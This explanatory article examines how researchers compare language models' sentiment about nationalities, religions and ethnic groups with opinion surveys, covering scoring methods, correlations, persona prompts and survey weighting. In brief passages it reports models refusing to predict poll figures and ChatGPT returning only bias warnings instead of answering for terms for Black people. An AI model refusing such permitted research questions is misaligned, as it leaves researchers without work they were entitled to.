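# Whether sentiment in language models tracks public opinion about social groups, and how to test it

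## The question, and the two kinds of measurement it compares

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of human writing. Some of that writing concerns nationalities, religions and ethnic groups, and models write more warmly about some of these groups than others. Researchers have begun to ask whether this variation follows public opinion. One question is whether models write more warmly about the groups that survey respondents rate more warmly. Another is whether the descriptions that models generate of how one group feels about another agree with what people tell pollsters.

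Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 43 January Final Topline* (2019) reports how US adults rated several racial and ethnic groups on a "feeling thermometer", where 0 means feelings as cold and negative as possible, 50 means no particular feeling either way, and 100 means feelings as warm and positive as possible. Asian respondents gave Black Americans an average rating of 62. In *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024) asked several language models a similar question, "In the U.S., do Asian people like Black people?", and used software to turn the replies into numbers. Suppose a model replies that relations vary but are mostly friendly, and the software scores the reply at +0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. The question is whether that score agrees with the survey average of 62.

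Both are mildly positive, but a researcher can say little more without a rule for converting one scale into the other. Even with such a rule, a single match would be weak evidence that the model's output follows attitudes. In the same survey, the average ratings that White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents gave to one another's groups all fell between 62 and 73, so a program that always printed 67 would be within six points of every average. A model might also reproduce the survey figure only because its training text included the published result. To distinguish a model whose output follows attitudes from these alternatives, a researcher needs many cases and has to check whether the model gets the differences between them right.

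The *rater group* is the group whose feelings are being measured (Asian Americans, above), and the *target group* is the group it rates (Black Americans). In that order, they form a *group pair*. The order matters because two groups can rate each other differently. Black respondents gave Asian Americans an average of 72, ten points warmer than the average Asian American respondents gave Black Americans. The survey result is the *criterion*, the outside measurement a researcher uses to check the model's number.

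### How attitudes could get into a model, and how they could change on the way

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software then either picks the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities (Ye, Jin and colleagues, *Large language model psychometrics*, 2025). Random draws can produce different answers to the same question, so researchers usually ask it several times and average the results.

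The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. In *pre-training*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. This produces a *base model*, which does little except continue text. In *post-training*, or tuning, they refine the base model for use, partly by rewarding outputs that human judges prefer and penalising those they do not.

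Prediction of this kind encourages a model to pick up attitudes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a thread on a web forum, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. Knowing who dislikes whom presumably helps. According to the paper, tuning then refines one particular character, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this character. If that is right, the reply to the question about Asian and Black Americans comes from a character that developers have shaped to be helpful, and nothing in the procedure resembles sampling Asian Americans.

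Direct evidence shows that text carries attitudes between groups, at least in a crude form. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) extracted sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from four collections of web text commonly used for pre-training. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 69% higher after "They are". Most of the 56 models studied showed a similar tilt when completing the two openings. To test the cause, the researchers trained some small, older models further on tweets by US partisans. The odds of a negative sentence had been 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are", and rose to 550% higher after this training. When the researchers removed both the positive "We are" sentences and the negative "They are" sentences from the tweets, GPT-2, the only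 model they tested this way, stayed at roughly its original level or below.

So hostility in the training text reaches the output. But the experiment concerned an unnamed "they", and all the models predate 2025. The result gives no particular reason to expect a model to rank Asian Americans' feelings toward Black, White and Hispanic Americans correctly.

The attitudes in the text can also differ from those in the population because people choose whether to post and developers choose which text to keep. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) examines one explanation for the gap between social media and public belief, that users who think they are in the minority keep their opinions to themselves. Analyzing existing posts cannot recover opinions that nobody posted. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested filtering methods identified from 55 technical reports on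 language models. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language, the variety of English associated with Black Americans, is often both underrepresented and misrepresented in open collections of pre-training text. For a pair such as Black Americans toward Asian Americans, a model may therefore learn more from what outsiders wrote about Black Americans than from what Black Americans wrote.

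Tuning could matter more than any of this. A developer who rewards tactful answers will tend to get tactful answers about every group pair, whatever the public thinks. When Hu and colleagues compared base models with tuned models of the same size, the tuned models showed less hostility toward "they", but their favour toward "we" was not reliably lower. Less hostility is welcome in an assistant, but it makes public opinion harder to infer from the model's answers.

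### What the two numbers measure

A *sentiment score* is a number for how positive or negative a model's output about a group is. One common tool, VADER, bases the score on the emotional charge of individual words and returns a value between −1 and +1. In examples that Hu and colleagues print from models' output, a sentence about "a group of talented young people" scores +0.51, a flat statement about a business that collects fees for research scores 0, and a polite apology to a customer scores −0.23, although the apology expresses no dislike of anyone. The score describes wording, so in a reply about a pair of groups, words such as "tension" or "discrimination" may lower it even if the reply goes on to describe warm feelings. A researcher therefore has to show whether the score also measures an attitude.

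An opinion survey uses a sample to estimate a fact about a whole population, such as the average rating that all Asian American adults would give if asked. In *Race in America 2019*, which reports the thermometer survey's wider findings, Horowitz, Brown and Cox (2019) used a panel of randomly selected adults and weighted their answers so that the sample matched the US adult population on age, education, region and other characteristics. Only 332 of the 6,637 respondents were Asian, and all 332 answered in English. The margin of sampling error for percentages from this group is plus or minus 8.1 points. The report adds that question wording can introduce further error.

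An average also leaves out how much individual ratings vary. Among the Asian respondents, 27% rated Black Americans at exactly 50, 34% rated them above 75, and 23% rated them below 50. Although the average of 62 is a fair summary of the group, most respondents gave a rating well above or below it.

### Comparing the numbers across several pairs

Once a researcher has both numbers for several group pairs, a correlation can show whether they rise and fall together. It is a single figure between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means that the two sets of numbers move together perfectly, 0 that they show no such tendency, and −1 that one falls whenever the other rises. Here are four invented pairs among three invented groups:

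| Group pair | Survey average (0 to 100) | Model's sentiment score (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| A toward B | 50 | 0.1 |
| B toward A | 60 | 0.2 |
| A toward C | 70 | 0.3 |
| C toward A | 80 | 0.8 |

The *Pearson correlation* accounts for the size of the gaps. It starts with each pair's distance from the average in both columns. A toward B, for example, is 15 points below the survey average of 65 and 0.25 below the model's average of 0.35. Multiplying the two distances for each pair and adding the four products gives 11.0. The largest total that columns with this much spread could produce is about 12.04, and dividing 11.0 by that gives a correlation of 0.91. It is below 1 because the survey scores rise in even steps while the model's scores jump at the end.

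The *Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. The four pairs have the same order in both columns, so it is exactly 1. Swapping the model's scores for the two middle pairs would lower Spearman to 0.8 and Pearson to 0.83.

Neither correlation measures whether the model's numbers are too high or too low overall. A model that gives thermometer readings directly might give 20, 30, 40 and 50 for the four pairs above. Both correlations would then be 1, but every reading would be 30 points too cold, and two pairs whose real ratings are warm (60 and 70) would come out as hostile. *Rank agreement*, the extent to which model and survey put groups or pairs in the same order, is therefore separate from *level error*, the distance between the model's numbers and the survey's on the same scale.

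### Who needs the answer

How much that distinction matters depends on what someone wants from the model. Pollsters and market researchers want cheap estimates of opinion, and surveys are getting harder to run. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) cites a fall in response rates to US telephone surveys from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. A common substitute is the *persona prompt*, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given nationality, party or other description. Researchers call a collection of such answers a silicon sample. Silicon samples are already sold commercially, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Esomar, a market-research association, has issued guidance for buyers.

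An estimate meant to replace a poll has to get the level right. Parikh and colleagues compared predictions that nine model set-ups made during the 2024 US election season with five polls. They asked the models directly for percentages, without giving them personas. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's *favourability*, the share of respondents with a favourable view of her, by 10 to 40%. Some other models declined to answer. An error of that size would mislead a campaign even if the models ranked the candidates correctly.

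A test on a different subject went better. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to contribute money to climate action. The predictions correlated with Gallup's survey results at 0.77 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Anyone offering an alternative to a survey should report both the correlation and the average error, as Powdthavee and Geiger do. Conventional statistical models did about as well, however, and the language models were less accurate for poorer and less digitally connected countries.

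Some users of silicon samples want whole artificial respondents, which are harder to get right. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real and generated respondents on their complete answers to 100 questions. For all six models, some real respondents had no close counterpart among the generated ones. In the main settings, the models did worse than a simple *baseline*, a prediction made without the model, which drew each answer independently from the totals for real respondents. Using those totals gave the baseline an advantage. Still, the result shows that matching the totals on each question does little to guarantee a match on the combinations of answers that real people give.

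Auditors want to know whose attitudes a model passes on to its users. They study the model itself, whereas pollsters use it to study the public. For auditors, then, high agreement with a survey doesn't show that a model is good. If a model writes about a religious minority as coldly as the majority rates that minority, it tracks opinion well, but an auditor may object to it for that very reason. It is more useful to compare the output with the views of several populations and see which it most resembles. Auditors also have to examine the text that users receive. Hu and colleagues did this with two public collections of about 1.5 million conversations between people and models, and found the us-and-them tilt in what both the people and the models wrote.

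Social scientists who use models to study culture can often tolerate the wrong level if the contrasts are right. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) extends silicon sampling to surveys of cultural taste, where much of the interest is in how preferences differ between kinds of people. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model, on the coverage of different news outlets. They compared the probabilities that each copy gave to possible answers with the survey answers of people who relied on that outlet. For attitudes to COVID-19 the correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the extra news. To turn probabilities into percentages they fitted a formula to the survey data, so the level came from the survey rather than the model.

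A study of attitudes between groups could work the same way if the model were right about which rater groups are warmer toward which targets. The invented model whose ratings are 30 points too cold for every pair would be accurate enough for such a study, but a pollster would need a survey to correct it.

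## What "a model's sentiment about a group" can mean

A researcher can measure a language model's sentiment about Black Americans in at least five ways. The results may not agree, and checking them requires different survey results.

| Meaning | What the researcher does | Survey figure to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Measures how strongly the model links the group's name with good or bad words | How warmly a population rates the target group overall |
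| Tone | Has the model write about the group and scores the wording | How warmly a population rates the target group overall |
| Own-voice rating | Asks the model to rate the group, or compares how it treats different groups in identical cases | How warmly a population rates the target group overall |
| Persona answer | Tells the model to answer as a member of the rater group | That rater group's rating of the target group |
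| Report | Asks the model how the rater group feels about the target group | That rater group's rating of the target group |

A researcher can get an own-voice rating by asking the model directly, for example, "How warmly do you feel toward Black Americans, from 0 to 100?" If the model declines, the researcher can instead test how it treats different groups, by sending two requests that differ only in the group they mention and comparing the responses.

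Persona answers and reports are easy to confuse. For a persona answer, the prompt might say that the model is an Asian American adult taking a survey and then ask the thermometer question about Black Americans. The researcher repeats this many times, preferably with personas of different ages and regions, and averages the ratings. For a report, the researcher asks the model how Asian Americans feel about Black Americans. The answer is a factual claim about other people, which can be true or false regardless of the model's tone. Tanaka and colleagues asked their models for reports but scored the replies with sentiment software, so their numbers also depend on tone. Asking for a thermometer reading would separate the reported attitude from the tone of the reply.

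### Which of the five have a rater group

When four groups rate one another, a survey produces twelve averages, one for each pairing of a rating group with a rated group. An association score produces only four numbers, one for each group's name. The score for "Asian Americans" is the same whether it is compared with ratings from Black, White or Hispanic respondents, so it can't match all three unless their average ratings are the same. Tone and own-voice ratings have the same limitation, because the prompt names a group to describe or judge but doesn't specify whose feelings the answer should express.

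These scores can still match a target group's overall standing, meaning how warmly some population rates it on average. The researcher has to name the population, since US and Indian adults might well rank religions differently.

A researcher could miss this problem by copying the four association scores into all twelve rows and correlating them with the survey. The correlation could be well above zero simply because some groups are more popular with everyone. If every rater group puts group D ten points above group E, any score that ranks D above E will get all of those comparisons right, even if it contains no information about how the rater groups differ.

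Persona answers and reports can show how one group feels about another because the prompt names both groups. Swapping the groups makes a new question, which the model can answer differently. Only these two kinds of output can therefore be right or wrong about how one particular group feels about another.

Researchers can tie associations to a rater group by training a separate model on each rater group's text. Chu and colleagues did roughly this when they trained copies of BERT on different news outlets, with each outlet's audience as the rater group. The method needs a lot of text from known sources. It also describes several specially trained models, so it can't show what one general-purpose model associates with a social group when representing different raters.

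### Associations between words

Researchers compared associations with surveys well before chatbots were common. Most of this work used *word vectors*, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. Software calculates the numbers from the text around the word, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to +1.

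A simple association score for a group is its average similarity to a set of good words minus its average similarity to a set of bad words. If the vector for "flower" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "lucky" and 0.10 to words like "disaster", its score is 0.20. If "insect" scores −0.10 on the same words, "flower" scores 0.30 higher.

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared twelve public sets of word vectors with survey answers. They asked 247 people to rate 57 identities, such as "judge", "thug", "mother" and "Hispanic". The 17 dimensions included how good or bad each identity seemed, how powerful or powerless, and how strongly it brought the family or politics to mind. The average correlation between vectors and survey answers was 0.32 across these data, three older datasets and all the scoring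 methods they used.

They also tested individual beliefs about where an identity falls on a dimension. For each belief, they took the other identities that respondents had placed clearly above or below that identity and counted how many the vectors put on the same side as respondents did. On average, the vectors placed 74.9% correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Accuracy was almost perfect for beliefs at the extremes of a dimension, but lower and much less predictable toward the middle.

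The 74.9% figure is favourable because it leaves out comparisons that were too close to call in the survey and, for each dimension, uses the scoring method that correlated best with the survey. A researcher without survey data would not know which method to pick.

For attitudes toward ethnic groups, the vectors' weakness in the middle of the scale is the more important result. Joseph and Morgan found that the vectors did better on dimensions where the average survey ratings varied more across identities (the correlation was 0.91). Thugs and mothers are far apart on a scale from bad to good, but the average ratings that groups in the Pew thermometer survey gave one another were at most 11 points apart. Ratings that close are probably the hardest for word vectors to put in order. Only six of the 57 identities were racial, ethnic or national groups, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of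 how well the vectors do on those groups.

The choice of method matters even when the model and the survey stay the same. In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in blanks in sentences. One method divides the probability of a word such as "smart" in "Asians are ___" by its probability when the group is also blank, then takes the logarithm of the ratio as the score. If the probability doubles when the sentence names the group, the score is about 0.69. Without this division, common adjectives would score high for every group. Another method calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change before "smart" became its first choice.

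Cao and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 25 US groups on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as cold and warm. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of comparisons that model and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For RoBERTa, tau ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 depending on the method. Even at 0.20, only about 60% of comparisons came out in the same order. The raters were asked to judge how American society views each group and to leave their own opinions aside. A few commented that they felt unqualified to speak for others.

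A model's associations seem to follow some kinds of attitude better than others. *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) used word vectors to predict the results of 95 implicit association tests. These tests measure how quickly people sort things as positive or negative, and treat a difference in speed between two concepts as a sign of an automatic preference. The pairs ranged from dogs and cats to gay and straight people. The standard word-vector score accounted for 13% of the variation in the results. The study then fitted a statistical model to human ratings of how negative or positive nearly 14,000 ordinary words are, and used it to estimate a rating for each concept from its vector. These estimates accounted for 26% of the variation, a correlation of 0.51.

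The same estimates were much more weakly related to what people said about their attitudes. Only three of 11 self-report measures had a statistically reliable relationship with the estimates. The strongest was with a question about how the wider culture regards the two concepts, where the estimates accounted for 13% of the variation. Opinion polls ask people to state their own feelings, so these weaker results are the ones that bear on whether the estimates track polls. They suggest that word associations reflect a group's reputation more than the feelings individuals would report.

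Some of the errors may reflect a word's other meanings rather than attitudes. The estimates favoured Pepsi over Coke, contrary to the test results, and Bhatia and Walasek suspect that this is because "coke" is also the name of a drug and a fuel. Group names such as "Black" and "White" have other meanings too, so estimates based on single words could have the same problem.

A score for how good or bad a group's associations are doesn't measure how prominent those associations are. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) separated the two in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*. For example, two invented groups might each have 50 associated words. For group A, five of the words concern warmth, four friendly and one unfriendly. For group B, 40 concern warmth, 32 friendly and eight unfriendly. The *direction* of the stereotype is the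 number of friendly words minus the number of unfriendly words, divided by the number of words about warmth, which is 0.6 for both groups. But words about warmth make up 10% of the associations for A and 80% for B. They call this share *representativeness*.

Direction accounted for only 3 to 6% of the variation in representativeness across 87 social categories in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and in SBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. For example, "welfare recipients" and "unemployed" had similarly negative directions for warmth in ChatGPT's answers, but warmth was a much larger part of the stereotype of welfare recipients. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the direction of ChatGPT's words alone accounted for 17% of the variation in how people thought society viewed the groups, and that adding representativeness and its interaction with direction raised this to 32%.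 A researcher who uses direction alone may therefore underestimate how much a model's associations have in common with public attitudes.

The study also shows how easily the five meanings can be confused. For SBERT, the researchers took the words whose vectors lay closest to each group's name, which is an association. For ChatGPT, they asked for 50 characteristics that most Americans would think describe the group, which is a report. They also asked ChatGPT how American society views each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls the answers the model's "internal" valence, but the question is about Americans, so they are reports with a single rater group. The directions in ChatGPT's reports agreed with people's own word lists better than SBERT's associations did, with correlations of 0.35 against 0.12 for warmth and 0.50 against 0.18 for competence. The models differed as well as the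 methods, so the gap can't show that reports are generally better.

### The tone of generated text

Associations are hard to measure in many current systems because companies often restrict access to a model's internal numbers. But anyone who can send a prompt can collect text and score its tone.

Hu and colleagues had each of the 56 models write about 2,000 sentences, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are", and used a separate model to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. After pooling the models and adjusting for sentence length and variety of vocabulary, they estimated that the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". The differences are smaller when expressed as percentages of sentences. If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that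 about 45% of the "We are" sentences were.

For 44 of the 56 models, Hu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the favour toward "we" from the average in human writing on the web. The same was true of hostility toward "they" for 42 models. In the version published in December 2024, which covers 77 models, they again report the pattern in nearly all base models and some tuned ones.

The experiment compared one set of texts with another. No opinion poll measures how people feel about "they", so the experiment can't show whether models are colder about the groups that people dislike more. It does show that a model's tone depends on how it is prompted. Many tuned models only repeated themselves when asked to complete "We are", so the researchers put a random sentence from the web before the request to get more variety. Among the few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, PaLM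 2 showed more favour toward "we" and more hostility toward "they" with the extra sentence, while Jurassic-2 showed less of both.

In a later study of Chinese models, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 297,600 responses from ten models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. Some prompts used only pronouns, and others presented one of 240 named social groups as either "we" or "they". Nearly all the models were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they", but many of the odds were only 0 to 20% higher, far below the averages in the English study. Base models were clearly more hostile to "they" than tuned models were.

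Even here, each prompt names only one group, so there are no group pairs. Pairs would need prompts that name both a speaker and someone else to describe, which would be close to persona prompts. The breakdown by named group also comes from a single base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so it is weak evidence about the tuned models that most people use.

Liu and colleagues measured two components of tone in each response: sentiment and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language that might drive someone out of a discussion. Criticism of a policy can be negative without being toxic, and a patronising compliment can be harmful even though its wording is positive. Tuned models often had smaller sentiment gaps between "we" and "they", but the toxicity gaps were more persistent. Measuring only sentiment would therefore have overstated how much of the difference tuning removed.

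### Ratings and treatment in the model's own voice

An even-handed model should judge the same act the same way whoever commits it. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested this by swapping the countries in 61 invented scenarios. In one scenario, an army drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. One version has a Russian army and Ukrainian victims, and the other reverses them. Depending on the task, the model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker, or argue for the country under attack.

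The researchers collected 5,600 pairs of responses to such paired prompts from seven models with publicly available weights. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the inconsistency between the two responses in each pair from 0 to 3 on each of five aspects: loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards and the assignment of blame. The maximum total score was 15.

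Two long answers always differ a little, so a raw score means little by itself. Rewording only the first line of the prompt gave an average score of 2.54 on the conflict scenarios, and exchanging the countries raised it to 3.78 on the same items. The researchers also ran the scenarios with fictional countries and with pairs that had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about these controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B).

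The seven models repeatedly treated some countries better than others. Together, they treated Ukraine better in 176 pairs of responses and Russia better in 28, with no clear favourite in 48. Israel did better than Iran by 171 to 22, and South Korea did better than North Korea by 192 to 23. Two findings make it harder to interpret these large differences as sentiment, as many readers would.

One possible source of unequal treatment is what a model takes to be true. In 22% of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected one version of the scenario as false or impossible but not the other. A model might do this because only one version fits what it has learned about the two countries. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to accept all the stated facts, this model's inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points, about half of its gap over the controls. Some of the unequal treatment may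 therefore come from beliefs about who is likely to attack whom. Users still get unequal answers, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to dislike.

A score for one model's attitude can also depend on the model that judges its responses, in this case Claude. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a subset of the responses, the overall inconsistency scores hardly changed. But the share of decided cases that favoured Iran over Israel rose from 13% to 36%, and the share that favoured North Korea over South Korea rose from 16% to 35%. Claude may have had leanings of its own, or hiding the names may have removed information that it needed. The design can't separate these explanations.

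The country pairs in this study differ from group pairs, despite looking similar, because the model judges both countries. Russia and Ukraine are characters in a story. The results don't measure how Russians feel about Ukrainians, so a survey of Russians would be the wrong criterion. A survey of how some population rates the two countries would be more suitable, although Abboud and colleagues did not use any poll.

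Adding a user's nationality to the prompt does not create a rater group either. It specifies who will read the answer, whereas a persona prompt specifies whom the model should answer as. Abboud and colleagues also tested this. The responses often changed, but the net shift toward the user's country was small, and it was statistically reliable for only one of the seven models.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model has memorised the Pew results and, when asked how warmly Asian Americans rate Black Americans, answers 62. This correctly reports Asian Americans' feelings, but it gives no reason to trust the model on pairs of groups that Pew never asked about. It also doesn't show whether the model's own writing about Black Americans is warm or cold.

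The same model is harder to classify under a persona prompt. If it answers 62 for every Asian American persona, its average will match Pew's exactly, but its answers will have none of the wide spread in Pew's data. Such a model is reporting the group's average in the first person. A test can detect this by measuring the spread of the answers as well as their mean.

Another difficult case is a model that developers have tuned to be kind about everyone, but that can still report who dislikes whom. Its tone and own-voice ratings would barely differ between target groups, and any small differences might be unrelated to a survey's results. Its reports of public opinion could still match the same survey closely. Testing only its tone and testing only its reports could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it tracks opinion, each correct for what was tested.

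In real models, a developer's caution can affect reports of public opinion as well as tone. Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT what most Americans think partly because more direct questions produced more warnings about bias. Even with the indirect wording, the model returned only warnings for terms for Black people, and the researchers had to drop that category. Counting those warnings as neutral answers would have placed Black Americans in the middle of the scale regardless of anyone's attitudes. Researchers should treat refusals as missing data and report how often they occur for each group.

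Associations can also remain when a score is flat. Joseph and Morgan examined word vectors that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. The correlation between the vectors and people's beliefs about gender was 0.05 for those researchers' own list of identities, but 0.4 for the identities Joseph and Morgan chose. Similarly, a model tuned for kindness could seem neutral about the groups its developers considered but less neutral about others.

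Finally, a model's tone and its stated ratings may disagree. It might rate two religions at 80 out of 100 and still write more coldly about one. An auditor concerned about what users read should give more weight to the tone, while a company that feeds the model's ratings into another system should focus on the ratings. Neither has to be treated as the model's real sentiment, but averaging them would hide the disagreement.

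In *Poli-Bias*, the severity ratings were related to the wording of the responses, but much of the difference in wording did not appear in the ratings. Swapping the two countries changed the rating by 0.37 points on average in the conflict and tension pairs, compared with 0.22 in the controls. The size of this change had a correlation of 0.57 with the judge's score for differences in how serious the two responses made the harm seem. At least half of the ratings were 10 out of 10, which left little room for them to differ between countries.

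A more direct check is to show a model its own descriptions and ask whether it agrees with them. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* describes a test of this kind, in which two Chinese models, Ernie and Qwen, first generated descriptions of 240 social groups. If a model answers that it disagrees with a hostile description it just wrote, its tone and its stated view conflict, and researchers should report a separate score for each.

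## What surveys measure when they ask about social groups

When a model's score disagrees with a survey, the survey may be at fault. Survey results depend on how the pollsters worded the question, whom they reached, when they asked and how candidly people answered. Two good surveys of the same population can differ by several points for these reasons, so a researcher shouldn't expect a model to match a survey more closely than that.

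### The form of the question

Researchers who use a feeling thermometer usually report the average rating. That average may leave some people out. For example, in *Group Perceptions in America*, Bedle (2024) let respondents skip any group whose name they didn't recognise.

Other surveys ask whether people have a favourable or unfavourable view. Pollsters then report either the favourable share or *net favourability*, which is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share. The choice between these figures can change the order of the groups. Suppose ten people rate three invented groups on a thermometer, and a researcher counts ratings above 50 as favourable, ratings below 50 as unfavourable and 50 as neutral:

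| Target group | Ratings | Favourable share | Net favourability | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six people at 60, four at 20 | 60% | +20 | 44 |
| B | Four people at 60, six at 50 | 40% | +40 | 54 |
| C | Five people at 90, three at 50, two at 40 | 50% | +30 | 68 |

Each measure ranks a different group first. Group A has the largest favourable share because six of the ten people mildly favour it, but the other four strongly dislike it. Group B, which nobody dislikes, has the highest net favourability. Group C has the highest average because five people strongly favour it. The favourable shares and net favourability rank the groups in opposite orders, so a model that ranked them A, C, B would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the favourable shares and −1 with net favourability, although both are calculated from the same answers.

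In real data too, the ranking of two groups can depend on whether we compare favourable shares or net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share). In September 2022, Pew asked 10,588 US adults for their views of seven religious groups. *Americans Feel More Positive Than Negative About Jews, Mainline Protestants, Catholics* (Tevington, 2023) reports that 34% had a favourable view of Catholics and 18% an unfavourable one. For mainline Protestants, who belong to older and generally more liberal denominations, the shares were 30% and 10%. Catholics therefore had a higher favourable share but lower net favourability, at 16 points compared with 20 for mainline Protestants.

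The question's form also determines how a survey records people who have no view. On a thermometer, someone who knows nothing about a group and someone who knows it well but has no strong feelings may both choose 50. The 2022 survey let people answer "neither favorable nor unfavorable" or say they didn't know enough to answer. Tevington told Deseret News that the new design made it possible to separate out people with a neutral opinion.

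### Who is doing the rating

The table below shows how many people in the 2022 survey were neutral or didn't know enough to say. It also shows each group's net favourability, first among all adults and then excluding the group's own members. The figures for all adults come from subtracting rounded percentages, except the one for atheists, which is from The Washington Times (2023).

| Target group | Neutral or don't know | Net favourability, all adults | Net favourability, non-members only |
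|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 58% | +29 | +27 |
| Mainline Protestants | 59% | +20 | +16 |
| Catholics | 47% | +16 | +5 |
| Evangelical Christians | 44% | +1 | −14 |
| Atheists | 55% | −4 | −9 |
| Muslims | 59% | −5 | −5 |
| Mormons | 59% | −10 | −12 |

People tend to rate their own group highly, which raises the overall rating of a large group more than that of a small one. Among Catholics, 66% had a favourable view of Catholics, compared with 26% of everyone else. Catholics are about a fifth of adults, so including their ratings raises the overall figure from 26% to 34%. Among Jews, 81% had a favourable view of Jews, but they are only about 2% of adults, so including their ratings raises the overall figure from 34% to 35%.

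Evangelicals change position the most between the two rankings. The whole public was about evenly divided on them, with 28% favourable and 27% unfavourable. Among people who were not evangelical, 18% were favourable and 32% unfavourable, which moves evangelicals from fourth place to last. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.75, so a model that reproduced one perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.75 with the other.

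When a researcher is studying attitudes between groups, members' ratings of their own group don't belong in the criterion, but removing them is not always easy. Pew's question about religion has no "evangelical" option, so Tevington counted Protestants as evangelical if they called themselves born-again or evangelical. She describes this as a rough proxy.

The survey also breaks down the ratings by rater group, so it can serve as a benchmark for how one group views another. Mormons' net view of evangelicals was +43, while born-again or evangelical Protestants' net view of Mormons was −12. Net views of Muslims ranged from +37 among Mormons to −20 among born-again or evangelical Protestants, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rating of −5. Atheists gave the most negative rating, −76 for evangelicals.

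### Small rater groups

The figures for Jewish raters come from 230 interviews, but weighting makes those interviews less informative than 230 equally weighted ones would be. Pollsters weight answers because a sample rarely contains every kind of person in the right proportion. If young adults make up 10% of the sample but 20% of the population, each young adult gets a weight of 2, and everyone else gets a weight slightly below 1. Pew weighted the 2022 survey by age, education, race, party, religion and several other characteristics.

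Weighting makes the sample more representative, but it makes the result less precise because it depends more heavily on a few people's answers. The *effective sample size*, as Pew Research Center defines it, is the number of interviews adjusted for this loss of precision. A common way to estimate it is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. For example, if 80 people have a weight of 0.5 and 20 have a weight of 3, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 200. The effective sample size is 10,000 divided by 200, or 50, which means these 100 interviews are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones.

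The 230 interviews with Jewish respondents had an effective sample size of 97. For a percentage near 50, the margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, or about 10 points here. It would have been about 6.5 points if all 230 interviews had counted equally. The 190 interviews with Mormon respondents had an effective sample size of 79 and a margin of error of 11 points.

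Net favourability is usually less certain than either the favourable or the unfavourable share. If half of the Jewish respondents gave no view of a group and the rest split evenly, the margin of error on the net figure would be about 14 points. The survey can therefore show that Jewish Americans view evangelicals unfavourably on balance, at −40. The 5-point gap between Mormons (−13) and Muslims (−8) is too small to show which group they view less favourably, so a model that reverses those two can't be shown to be wrong.

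The survey's results don't include ratings by Muslims. The sample sizes imply that Pew Research Center interviewed only 54 Muslims, and Pew never reports on a group with fewer than 100 interviews or an effective sample size below 50. It generally requires an effective sample size of at least 100, but occasionally reports on smaller groups if it also publishes the uncertainty. A model will still answer a question about how Muslim Americans feel about Jews, but researchers can't use this survey to check the answer. They would need a survey with many more Muslim respondents, which Pew sometimes conducts. In a May 2026 survey, *Muslims and religiously unaffiliated view Palestinians more favorably than other groups do*, Pew reported that 26% of Muslims and 83% of Jews had a favourable view of the Israeli people.

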